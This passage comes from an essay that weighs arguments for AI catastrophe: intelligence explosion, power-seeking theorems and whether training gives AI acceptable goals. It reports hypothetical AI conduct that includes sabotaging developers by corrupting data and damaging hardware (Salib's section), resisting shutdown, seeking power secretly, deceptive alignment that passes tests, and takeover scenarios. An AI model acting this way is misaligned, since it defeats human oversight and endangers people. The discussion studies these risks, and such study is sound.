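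However, step 2 doesn't depend on this part of the dispute. Bales and colleagues point out that we can restate the whole argument without the word "intelligence". It then depends on whether AI becomes extremely capable at the tasks that would let it affect the world, such as science, persuasion and making money. If Pinker is right that these are separate skills, AI would have to surpass us at each one. That would make progress less even, but it would be an obstacle only if some important skill stopped improving.

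Pinker's point about observation and experiment is stronger. A three-year drug trial will take three years however clever the person or machine that designed it. AI's successes in mathematics don't refute this, because mathematicians rarely need experiments. The need for experiments limits how quickly AI can learn about the world, but it doesn't obviously limit how much AI can eventually learn. People need experiments too, and some still become far better scientists than others.

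*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) supports Alexander's view of the ceiling with the history of Go. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is a favourable case because a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear. Still, it shows that progress doesn't stall at the human level when the feedback is good.

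One fairly good reason to expect a slowdown near the human level is that language models learn mainly from human writing, and a system that only imitates its sources might never do much better than the best of them. The recent proofs are strong evidence against this where answers can be checked, because no human had written those proofs down for a model to imitate. The reason still has some force where only human judgement can tell a good answer from a bad one.

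Pinker's long reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It then notes that the scenario's most likely year, 2027, is about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because in the scenario AI takes off in 2027 and the killing happens in mid-2030. Pinker did not change his position on intelligence. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and deducts half a point for taking fifty pages to say it.

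Pinker is surely right that intelligence is a mechanism, but engineers improve mechanisms all the time. A jet engine is good at some things and not others, yet it can propel a plane faster than any bird can fly. To establish a limit on AI near human level, Pinker would need to show that engineers can't build a mechanism much better than the human brain.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

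Everything so far is compatible with slow progress past the human level. In the more dramatic version of step 2, AI will help to build better AI, which will help to build still better AI, in a feedback loop. Chalmers's 2010 paper gives the standard argument. He calls human-level machines "AI", machines that surpass most people "AI+", and machines far beyond us "AI++". Bales and colleagues explain how he argues from each level to the next.

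Human-level AI leads to AI that is cleverer than people (AI+) if people build the first machines by an "extendible" method, one that produces better machines when developed further. Copying a human brain might not be extendible, because a perfect copy is only as clever as the original, but a machine built that way could look for an extendible method. AI+ then leads to far cleverer AI (AI++) because of what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, so a machine that can design something cleverer than itself will produce a machine that can do the same.

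In Bostrom's 2014 version, the speed of progress depends on the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving AI and on how strongly the problem resists that effort, which he calls recalcitrance. Progress is fast when the effort is large and the recalcitrance is low. After a point he calls "crossover", most of the effort comes from AI itself, so every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

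A simple equation shows when such a loop speeds up. Let *I* be AI's ability at research. Suppose that each doubling of *I* multiplies the research effort by 2^*a*, and also makes each further percentage gain 2^*b* times harder to find. Then, for some constant *k*,

growth rate of *I* = *k* × *I*^*a* / *I*^*b* = *k* × *I*^(*a* − *b*)

The outcome depends on whether *a* is bigger than *b*. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make *I* about a thousand times larger.

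| *a* − *b* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes 29% less time | 3.3 years |
| 0 | Takes the same time | 10 years |
| −0.5 | Takes 41% more time | 75 years |

On the first line, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 3.4 years. That can't happen in reality, so something must eventually push *a* down or *b* up. Someone who expects an explosion only has to claim that this happens well above the human level. On the last line, AI still improves itself and each improvement helps with the next, but the process keeps slowing down. So an explosion requires both that AI can improve AI and that each round of improvement helps more than the problem gets harder.

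Bales and colleagues raise a more basic worry about equations of this kind, which is that "twice as intelligent" may mean nothing. We may be able to rank minds by intelligence without being able to say how many times more intelligent one is than another. The equation makes more sense if *I* stands for something we can measure, such as how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power.

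### Do good ideas get too hard to find?

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argues against this mechanism. He thinks the claim that an explosion will happen is extraordinary, so its defenders need to provide strong evidence for it. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead.

Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For decades, the number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law), but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, that chips run into physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. He also argues that Chalmers gives too little support for the proportionality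 thesis, and that Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are weak.

In the equation's terms, the chip figures show that *b* is greater than zero, but not that it is greater than *a*. Chip density doubled about 21 times from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 15% for each doubling. If AI research were like chip design, and doubling AI's ability added more than 15% to the effort going into AI research, the loop would speed up. Human research has slowed despite growing effort partly because it takes over twenty years to raise and train a new researcher. But a company with enough chips can copy an AI researcher in minutes.

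AI research may not be like chip design, and in other fields ideas seem to become harder to find at a faster rate. The bottleneck objection is also more serious than the chip figures suggest. If a laboratory spends half its time thinking and half running experiments on a fixed number of chips, AI that made the thinking ten times faster would make the whole process only 1.8 times faster. Even instant thinking would at most double the speed, unless better thinking also reduced the number of experiments needed.

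Erdil has doubts about this sort of feedback loop, which he calls a software-only singularity. It would start with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI would use those resources more and more efficiently, until ten years of progress took perhaps six months. Patel reports that Erdil thinks this is 10–20% likely in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50% likely. They agree on how the loop would work but disagree about whether it would continue for many rounds before stalling.

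Bales and colleagues reply that the proportionality thesis is less outlandish than it sounds. A better AI could help indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas for a quite different system. The improvement could take years of trial and error, and the thesis only has to hold until AI is far beyond us. They conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case. But they defend the thesis by allowing it to work slowly, and few people would call years of trial and error an explosion, even though they might still lead to superintelligence.

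### Would one system race ahead of everyone else?

Hanson disputes who would get ahead more than how fast change would come. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides economic history into foraging, farming and industry. The world economy took hundreds of thousands of years to double under foraging, about a thousand under farming, and about fifteen in recent times. If AI brought another jump as large as the one from farming to industry, the doubling time would fall to about three months.

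Hanson thinks this century could bring major change. He argues that growth in each period came from many small innovations that spread from one place to another. He expects AI to improve in the same way, with many competing firms copying one another's methods. For a single system to get far ahead of all the others, it would have to find a long series of large improvements that nobody else could find, buy or steal. He thinks this would be very unlike the history of software.

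One reply is that it's hard to know which past trend to extend. The growth of the world economy suggests a different answer than the one-year rise of Go programs. To choose between them, we have to look at how AI research works, which the appeal to history was meant to make unnecessary.

So far the evidence fits Hanson's picture. As Amodei has said, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the same lead matters more if progress speeds up. If ten years of progress took six months, as in Erdil's description, a company three months ahead would have a lead of five ordinary years. Rivals might copy its methods as quickly as they do now and still be too far behind to catch up. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends partly on the explosion being mild.

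### Would AI want to improve itself?

Defenders of the argument usually assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that making yourself smarter would probably help you achieve whatever you want.

The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepts the usual reasons for thinking that a more capable AI would be dangerous to people, and observes that it would be dangerous to less capable AIs for the same reasons. Suppose that an AI trained to make paperclips has actually come to value bending metal into paperclips. It trains a more capable successor on the same task. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient than bending, and comes to value casting. This is a disaster for the first AI, because a more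 powerful rival now wants all the metal.

Salib thinks simpler kinds of self-improvement have problems too. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if each copy's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, the copies are competitors. An AI could build faster hardware without changing its goals, but it might need a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

Whether an AI would see the danger in time depends on which of three abilities it gets first: improving itself, understanding the risk, or aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks understanding the risk is the easiest. Most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could explain it, but very few people can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects AIs of roughly human ability to refuse to improve themselves until they have solved alignment, which would give people time to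 solve it first. He predicts that AI will plateau at about the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

The qualification is the weak point. At present, people decide whether to build the next model, and AI does the work it is told to. Salib acknowledges that people could waste the opportunity by pushing ahead themselves. He suggests that AIs might then work together to stop us by corrupting data, planting bugs and damaging hardware. Our safety would then depend on AIs that were already deceiving and sabotaging their makers.

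Another reply is that an AI whose goal didn't refer to itself, such as "let there be as many paperclips as possible", could make copies of itself without creating rivals. And even if ninety-nine AIs out of a hundred refused to build a successor, the hundredth could still build one, either because it misjudged the risk or because it had no lasting goals to protect. Salib answers that small groups of AIs may be better than people at cooperating, perhaps because they can inspect one another's code. This answer is less reassuring now that companies run huge numbers of AI agents, not small groups.

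Salib's argument against step 2 works only if AIs have goals they want to protect and alignment is hard. An AI would have no reason to refuse if it had no such goals, or if alignment were easy enough that its goals were not at risk. The argument therefore lowers the chance of step 2 most in the situations where steps 3 and 4 are most likely to be true, and anyone who uses it to doubt step 2 should account for this when estimating steps 3 and 4.

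### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence about the feedback loop comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, in which it examined internal data and interviewed staff. METR published its report on 5 November 2026, and *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the findings. METR combined the results of many tests into one score and found that, since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29.

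METR concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, though it says this is a guess, and it thinks other causes probably played a part when the acceleration began.

From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. This is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, because the extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace and AI is credited with 80% of it. They stress that this is much more impressive than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power, and faster employees still have to wait for it.

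The 1.7 figure is uncertain. When METR tried different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, its estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.5. Most of the tests also had clear goals and checkable answers, the kind AI does best on. The acceleration probably happened, but its size and cause are much less certain.

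METR's figures also come from a single company, Anthropic. It may be ahead of its rivals in using AI for research, or may have sped up for reasons that don't apply to them, so we can't tell from the figures how much AI has sped up the whole industry.

Even if AI made research 1.7 times faster, that could be a one-time gain, like the gain from giving every researcher a better computer. For an explosion, the equation above requires the speed-up to keep growing as AI improves, and to grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. Lifland and colleagues consider a path from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November, which would be very fast growth. But two estimates can't show whether growth will keep accelerating, and one of these is partly a guess. We would learn far more from a second investigation like METR's in a year's time.

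### Do the later steps need an explosion?

Step 2 is that far more capable AI follows, whether quickly or slowly. If *a* and *b* are equal and each doubling takes five years, *I* is still about a thousand times larger after fifty years. Alexander likewise doesn't assume rapid growth in his argument about GPT-9, and he doesn't mention self-improvement. A person who accepts all of Thorstad's and Hanson's objections can therefore still expect superintelligence this century.

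Steps 3 and 4 don't require an intelligence explosion either, since they are about AI systems' goals. Step 6 doesn't always require individual AIs that are far more capable than people. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a very large population of capable AIs that cooperated might gain a great deal of power through numbers alone. They add that people may hand power to useful systems, for example by letting them control military drones.

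Speed matters most for step 5. If AI takes thirty years to go from matching us to far exceeding us, people will see many generations of systems misbehave in small ways and have time to study them, write laws and change course. If it takes six months, they may get only one or two chances to do so. An explosion would also make it more likely that a single company or system ends up far ahead, with no rival strong enough to restrain it. Anyone who thinks an explosion is unlikely should therefore leave their estimate for step 2 by 2100 fairly high, and raise their estimate of the chance that people step in before it is too late.

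## Will advanced AI have long-range goals and seek power to achieve them?

Step 3 is that some advanced AI will pursue long-range goals. A machine could be very capable without doing this. For example, it could answer any question in physics but sit idle until somebody asked one. The step doesn't include seeking power, but people mostly worry about it because power may be useful for almost any long-range goal.

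### Degrees of goal-directedness

Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A cleverer thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system much further along would keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a vast mining empire. The spectrum ends with a utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome a number (its utility) and always picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. No real machine could do all the calculations, so Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything, including a person, that pushes towards a goal without fully maximising.

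Her "weak pseudo-agent" is much further from a maximiser than people are. She imagines a robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough rules it could reliably tidy a house. But it would not look for new ways to tidy, and none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself. The three robots below all tidy the same house.

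| Robot | How it decides what to do | What it does when it finds a locked door |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | Looks up the rule for its present situation | Whatever the rule is, or nothing |
| Limited planner | Works out a sensible order for today's jobs | Tries another door, asks the owner or gives up |
| Maximiser of tidiness | Compares every plan it can think of | Whatever leads to the most tidiness, perhaps including moving the owner out |

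"Goal-directed" can describe either a limited planner or a maximiser, and in everyday use an AI's owner might not notice the difference. Grace worries that the reasons people give for expecting goal-directed AI are reasons to expect a limited planner, even though they fear a maximiser.

### Why people might build agents, or get them by accident

The simplest reason to expect agents is that they are worth money. An AI without goals can do much of the same thinking, but a person has to decide what the objective requires and ask for each piece of work. An agent does this too. Bales and colleagues cite an opposing argument from the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that people can build advanced AI without goals of this kind and would do better to.

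Even buyers who want an agent may not want a maximiser. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal does terrible things, customers should notice small versions of the problem early and pay for something tamer. She expects the market to favour a level of agency that gets users most of what they want without side effects they mind. That level is probably higher than would be best for everyone, since some of the harm falls on people other than the users.

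This is a good argument about the typical product, but step 3 only requires that *some* advanced AI has long-range goals. A few unusual buyers would be enough, if their AI is also powerful enough for the later steps.

Training could also produce agents unintentionally. If pursuing goals is a good way to do complicated work, training that selects for doing such work well may produce a system that pursues goals. In 2022 Grace guessed that training was producing something more like the rule-based robot. A system relying on stored habits can perform well as long as new situations resemble old ones, so the case for accidental agents gets stronger as tasks get longer and more varied.

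### The money pump

Coherence arguments are more abstract. Suppose an AI prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a pear, and a pear to an apple. It starts with a pear and will pay a cent whenever it can swap its fruit for one it prefers.

1. It pays a cent to swap the pear for a banana.
2. It pays a cent to swap the banana for an apple.
3. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a pear.

The AI has its pear back and has lost three cents, and a trader can repeat this until the AI runs out of money. Defenders of the argument think that a sufficiently advanced AI would not let anyone exploit it this way. They conclude that it would behave like an expected utility maximiser, and so would have goals.

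Adam Bales and colleagues report that he and another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, have disputed the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising utility. For example, an AI could keep its circular preferences but refuse to pay for anything it had already given away, which would limit its losses here to two cents.

An AI with inconsistent preferences might also try to fix them and fail. Grace imagines one that ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices that it is confused about oranges and moves them down to the level of pears. But it still ranks pears above apples, so it is as inconsistent as before. She suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but nobody has measured how strong the pressure towards consistency is or how quickly it works.

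A deeper problem is that an AI can be perfectly coherent without caring about the state of the world. Perhaps the AI with the fruit enjoys swapping, so it prefers a pear it gets after three swaps to one it never swapped, and the swaps are worth three cents to it. The rule-based robot is coherent too, if we say that it values moving north in hallways. Gallow generalizes this in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), proving that if an agent can have desires about its own choices as well as their results, then for any option in any decision, infinitely many sets of desires would make that option the best one.

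So coherence leads to ambitious plans only if the AI cares mainly about results. A defender of the coherence argument can reply that it will, because companies pay for results. That seems reasonable, but it relies on the economic argument, so the coherence argument shouldn't count as a separate reason of equal weight.

### Three claims about power

Instrumental convergence is the usual bridge from having goals to seeking power. Bostrom's statement of it is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the two halves of this statement and adds a third claim:

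1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

The first claim is the easiest to defend, but Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments for it still need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In Bostrom's wording, promoting a goal means raising the chance of achieving it.

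Even if power would be useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI would be likely to seek it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time it would take, and the attempt would probably fail. Some people reply that seeking power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the AI's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. This answer is only partly convincing, since time and the risk of failure are drawbacks for almost any goal, and greater ability does reduce them.

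The third claim is much stronger still. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month but, like most people, doesn't want to dominate the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about their people.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which models the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. A state's power is roughly how much reward an agent could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions.

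Suppose a robot can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or enter a room with three spots and stay in any one of them. Its only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. If the shutdown state and the three spots each get a random reward between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. The room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. Shutdown is the robot's best choice only if it gets the highest of the four rewards, which has a one in four chance of happening. If the room had 99 spots, the chance would be one in a hundred.

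The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be random in this way. If you assign any four numbers to the four places in every possible order, at least as many of the assignments will favour the room as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. If you keep the rules but change what earns points, most scoring systems still make it better to avoid the ghosts at first, because a living player can reach thousands of other situations.

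These results are not true by definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The action that leads to less power is still the best one for two-thirds of random reward functions.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only optimal behavior in finite worlds, and that trained systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. They also acknowledge that the claim that agents will gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture, and that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

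Thorstad thinks this leaves out most of what the argument needs. An agent with power, in this technical sense, is well placed to achieve its goals, which could be to help humanity or save the whales. Proving that agents avoid shutdown also doesn't prove that they want to disempower people. It is mainly a reply to the objection that we could switch off an AI that already wanted to disempower us.

His second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the robot's shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The robot counts sheep in each state and can move freely between them, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room has three spots, the highest reward falls in Dreamland for 100 out of 103 reward functions, or about 97%. By the reasoning that made shutdown unlikely, those reward functions should send the robot off to count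 sheep forever. If that is right, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. But if it is wrong because any intelligent robot would see that the dream states are all much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what the robot would do.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging their rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her, but he was never equally likely to grow up with either set of values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more arrangements in which he is a criminal, without making him any more likely to be one.

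This last objection limits how far the theorems apply but doesn't refute them. The theorems describe what someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals should expect, and Turner and colleagues note that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. Developers know something about their systems' goals because they train those systems. Step 4 covers how much that knowledge helps.

### What an agent with random desires would do

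Gallow accepts the assumption of complete ignorance and asks what follows from it. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, is perfectly rational, and her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are, but she does have three biases.

If her desires follow a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to pick actions that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, she has three possible actions, and her chances of picking them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

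She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or switch to new desires that will make her take the first prize. She might care about the switch itself as well as the prize, so she could like any of three outcomes best. She keeps her desires in two of them, so if we know nothing else, the probability that she keeps them is two in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes a stronger claim, that instrumental rationality *requires* an agent to preserve its goals.

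Finally, she favours actions that allow more choices later. Suppose she sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait.

This third bias, toward having further choices, looks most like a desire for power, but it isn't the same as self-preservation and can lead Sia to take strange risks. Gallow imagines that she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, she will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices.

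Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do it.

Bales and colleagues point out a weakness in this analysis: nobody will build Sia. Real AI systems will get their goals from human intentions, training data and the limits of technology. Those goals might make power-seeking more or less likely than Gallow's results suggest. Gallow accepts that we need evidence about what goals real systems will have.

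### The reply: power within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that instrumental convergence is partly true, in reply to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including results that depend on chance. An agent that survives can do nothing, which would leave the world roughly as it would have been if the agent had been destroyed, or it can do something else. Survival therefore gives it every option that destruction would, plus others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set of options in such a case. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

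Dreamland doesn't affect this result, because in the room the robot wouldn't have the option of counting sheep forever. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about final outcomes. If it may also care about how it reaches them, as Gallow allows, then doing nothing after resisting shutdown is a different outcome from obeying, and neither set of options includes the other. Tarsney answers that someone who knows nothing about an agent should think it as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. That is fair under complete ignorance, but developers would presumably try to train agents to be averse to it.

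Real choices also usually involve trade-offs, and then "more power" may have no clear meaning. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first position, which lets it do so with certainty. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. We can't say which position agents tend to prefer unless we know something about their goals.

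This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could gain nearly complete control, because the power to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Suppose a bid for control gives an agent everything it wants if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent that expects to get 10% of what it wants without the bid should try if its chance of success is above 10%, while one that expects to get 99% should try only if its chance is above 99%. A contented agent therefore has little reason to try when its rivals are well matched, but it might if it were so far ahead of them that it would almost certainly succeed. A high estimate for step 2 should therefore raise the estimate that AI will seek power.

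Tarsney notes that power need not come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering pizza will all give way to anyone who asks for a topping, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way. He also responds to the point that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely" by arguing that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but his results show only that random agents favour power when they give up little to get it. They don't show a 50% chance that an agent would give up a lot to try to rule the world.

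### Goals that run out

Some goals also give an agent little use for power. Gallow imagines a Sia who wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Taking over the dairy industry first would delay the delivery. Likewise, Grace writes that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in playing better. She thinks companies may have little reason to train AI to care about the very distant future, since people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years.

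Rules can also limit a goal. An AI that wants to increase sales but will not lie or break the law has fewer ways to gain power, and no reason to look for the forbidden ones. Thorstad's bank robbery example depends on such scruples.

Short-term goals are safer the longer it takes to gain power. If gaining power would take an AI thirty years, a goal for the current financial year gives it no reason to try. If progress is so fast that a few months would be enough, a one-year goal might give it a reason. Rules against seeking power depend on training, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* how that training could go wrong. Power often helps an AI get results that its trainers reward, so punishing it whenever they catch it seeking power might teach it to seek power secretly.

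Developers are also deliberately giving AI systems longer-range goals. Tarsney describes how they turn a language model into an agent: a person states an objective in plain language, the model writes a plan, and a program carries out the plan and returns the results so that the model can revise it. He expected people to choose increasingly agentic systems because they can replace human labour. Companies now run large numbers of agents on long tasks, which makes part of Grace's 2022 scenario of a world without much danger from agents out of date. In that scenario, customers mostly wanted systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything else.

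### What present agents show

These agents are strong evidence that people will build AI that plans and works towards an objective for a long time, but weaker evidence that AI will have lasting goals of its own. A courier may spend three days driving a parcel across Europe, solving problems along the way, and stop caring about it once it is delivered. An agent that works on a program for a day may be similar, since its objective came from a user's instructions and the next user will give it a different one.

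There would be better evidence that an agent has a lasting goal if it kept advancing the same cause across unrelated jobs, or did its current job worse to achieve something that mattered only after the job ended. Completing long tasks as instructed can't show this, because an agent might do the work well whether or not it had a hidden long-range goal.

Experiments on power-seeking have a similar limitation. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite a 2023 study in which the language models fine-tuned to maximise a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions in the game. This fits the theory, since the models trained to pursue a goal harder also sought more power. But the study doesn't show whether the models would have any goals after the game ended.

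However, an AI could satisfy step 3 without a hidden goal. A company could tell an agent to keep its business growing, give it a memory and a bank account, and set no end date. The agent would then have a long-range goal, even though it came from an instruction the company could withdraw. Grace imagines an AI that uses plans and forecasts to make Walmart profitable but never tries to manipulate everyone's brains, because it behaves like a person with that aim and doesn't maximise anything. Present agents mostly seem closer to this than to her example of a thermostat with a mining empire. The open question in step 3 is whether that will still be true of much more capable agents after much more training on results.

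## Will training fail to give AI acceptable goals?

Developers train a language model until it behaves as they want, and any goals it has come from that training rather than being entered directly. Step 4 is that some advanced AI with long-range goals will end up with goals that conflict with ours, even though its developers tried to prevent this. Optimists and pessimists openly disagree about this premise, and since 2025 they have had experiments as well as analogies to argue about.

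### What training rewards

The text a language model produces depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first have the model predict human-written text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Developers then do the same with examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and gradient descent makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

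The scores depend on what the model does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Harms's reply to Adelstein quotes an example that Yudkowsky and Soares published alongside their book. An AI learns to paint a barn red. It may care about red barns, or it may like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner. Most likely it has a mixture of preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, so it's hard to tell them apart from the training scores. But suppose the owner goes away and the red paint runs out. An AI that likes bright colours might carry on in yellow, while one that likes approving looks might stop.

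One way training can fail is goal misgeneralization, which Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* defines as learning an objective that fits the training data but differs from the intended one when conditions change. A second failure is deceptive alignment, in which an AI understands its training well enough to behave well as long as that serves its other goals. Developers can look for misgeneralization by testing the AI in new conditions. Deceptive alignment is harder to find, because an AI that recognises a test can behave well to pass it.

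### The case that training will fail

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored whatever helped animals leave descendants, but it would have been hard to predict from this that people would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. People also invented birth control, which lets them enjoy sex without having children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training will similarly give an AI drives that go along with the useful behavior it rewards, and that the AI, when it becomes more powerful, will satisfy those drives in ways its developers never intended. They conclude that its preferences will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

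Adelstein asked which of an AI's habits corresponds to humans liking sex. Harms suggests being polite, refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, telling people what they want to hear and ending answers with a question. Each tends to earn a good score in training, but an AI that wanted any of them for its own sake could do strange things to get more of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a safe design must work the first time. Engineers can test their methods only while AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, but the methods must still work once AI is strong enough to do both.

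The comparison with evolution is a reason to think that an AI's goals will be hard to predict. The conclusion that they will almost certainly be unacceptable requires the further assumption that acceptable goals are a tiny share of those training is likely to produce. Counting possible goals can't establish this, for the same reason that counting possible minds couldn't. That share depends on how closely training controls which goals an AI ends up with.

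### The case for alignment by default

Some people expect "alignment by default", meaning that methods similar to those companies already use will be enough to avoid giving AI catastrophic goals. Adelstein gives this a 70% chance.

One argument that training will succeed is that it acts on behavior much more directly than evolution does. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network, and they think it is more like how a brain learns than how a species evolves. A child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably grow up to agree.

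They are right about the mechanism, so evolution is a poor guide to how badly training will fail. But their example also suggests a way training could go wrong. Some medieval merchants who grew up with a ban on interest drew up contracts that paid it under another name. Their upbringing taught them the rule but didn't stop them from finding convenient exceptions.

Adelstein also argues that developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They can imagine new situations and train AI to behave well in them, while evolution had no way to prepare our ancestors for condoms. Harms agrees that this difference matters and finds some hope in it, but doubts that developers will foresee enough. He imagines a digital copy of a human mind that alters itself until all it wants is to accumulate money by working as an accountant. Practically nothing in a language model's training concerns how to treat such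 a being, and a superintelligence might encounter many things that are just as new.

Adelstein's third argument is that developers can punish the worst acts most heavily, so AI will learn not to try to kill or disempower people. Harms answered that developers can punish an act only if it occurs in training, and doubted that anyone was training AI on simulated takeovers. An AI clever enough to recognise a simulation might also learn to behave well only in simulations.

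Optimists can reply that good behavior generalizes, so an AI that respects human life in conversation will also respect it when piloting a robot. Harms thinks generalization could also make things worse. In most training tasks, an AI that runs out of time or computing power is more likely to fail, so an AI that generalizes well might come to want resources and safety for their own sake. Both kinds of generalization could happen in the same system, and we can't tell from these arguments which would be stronger.

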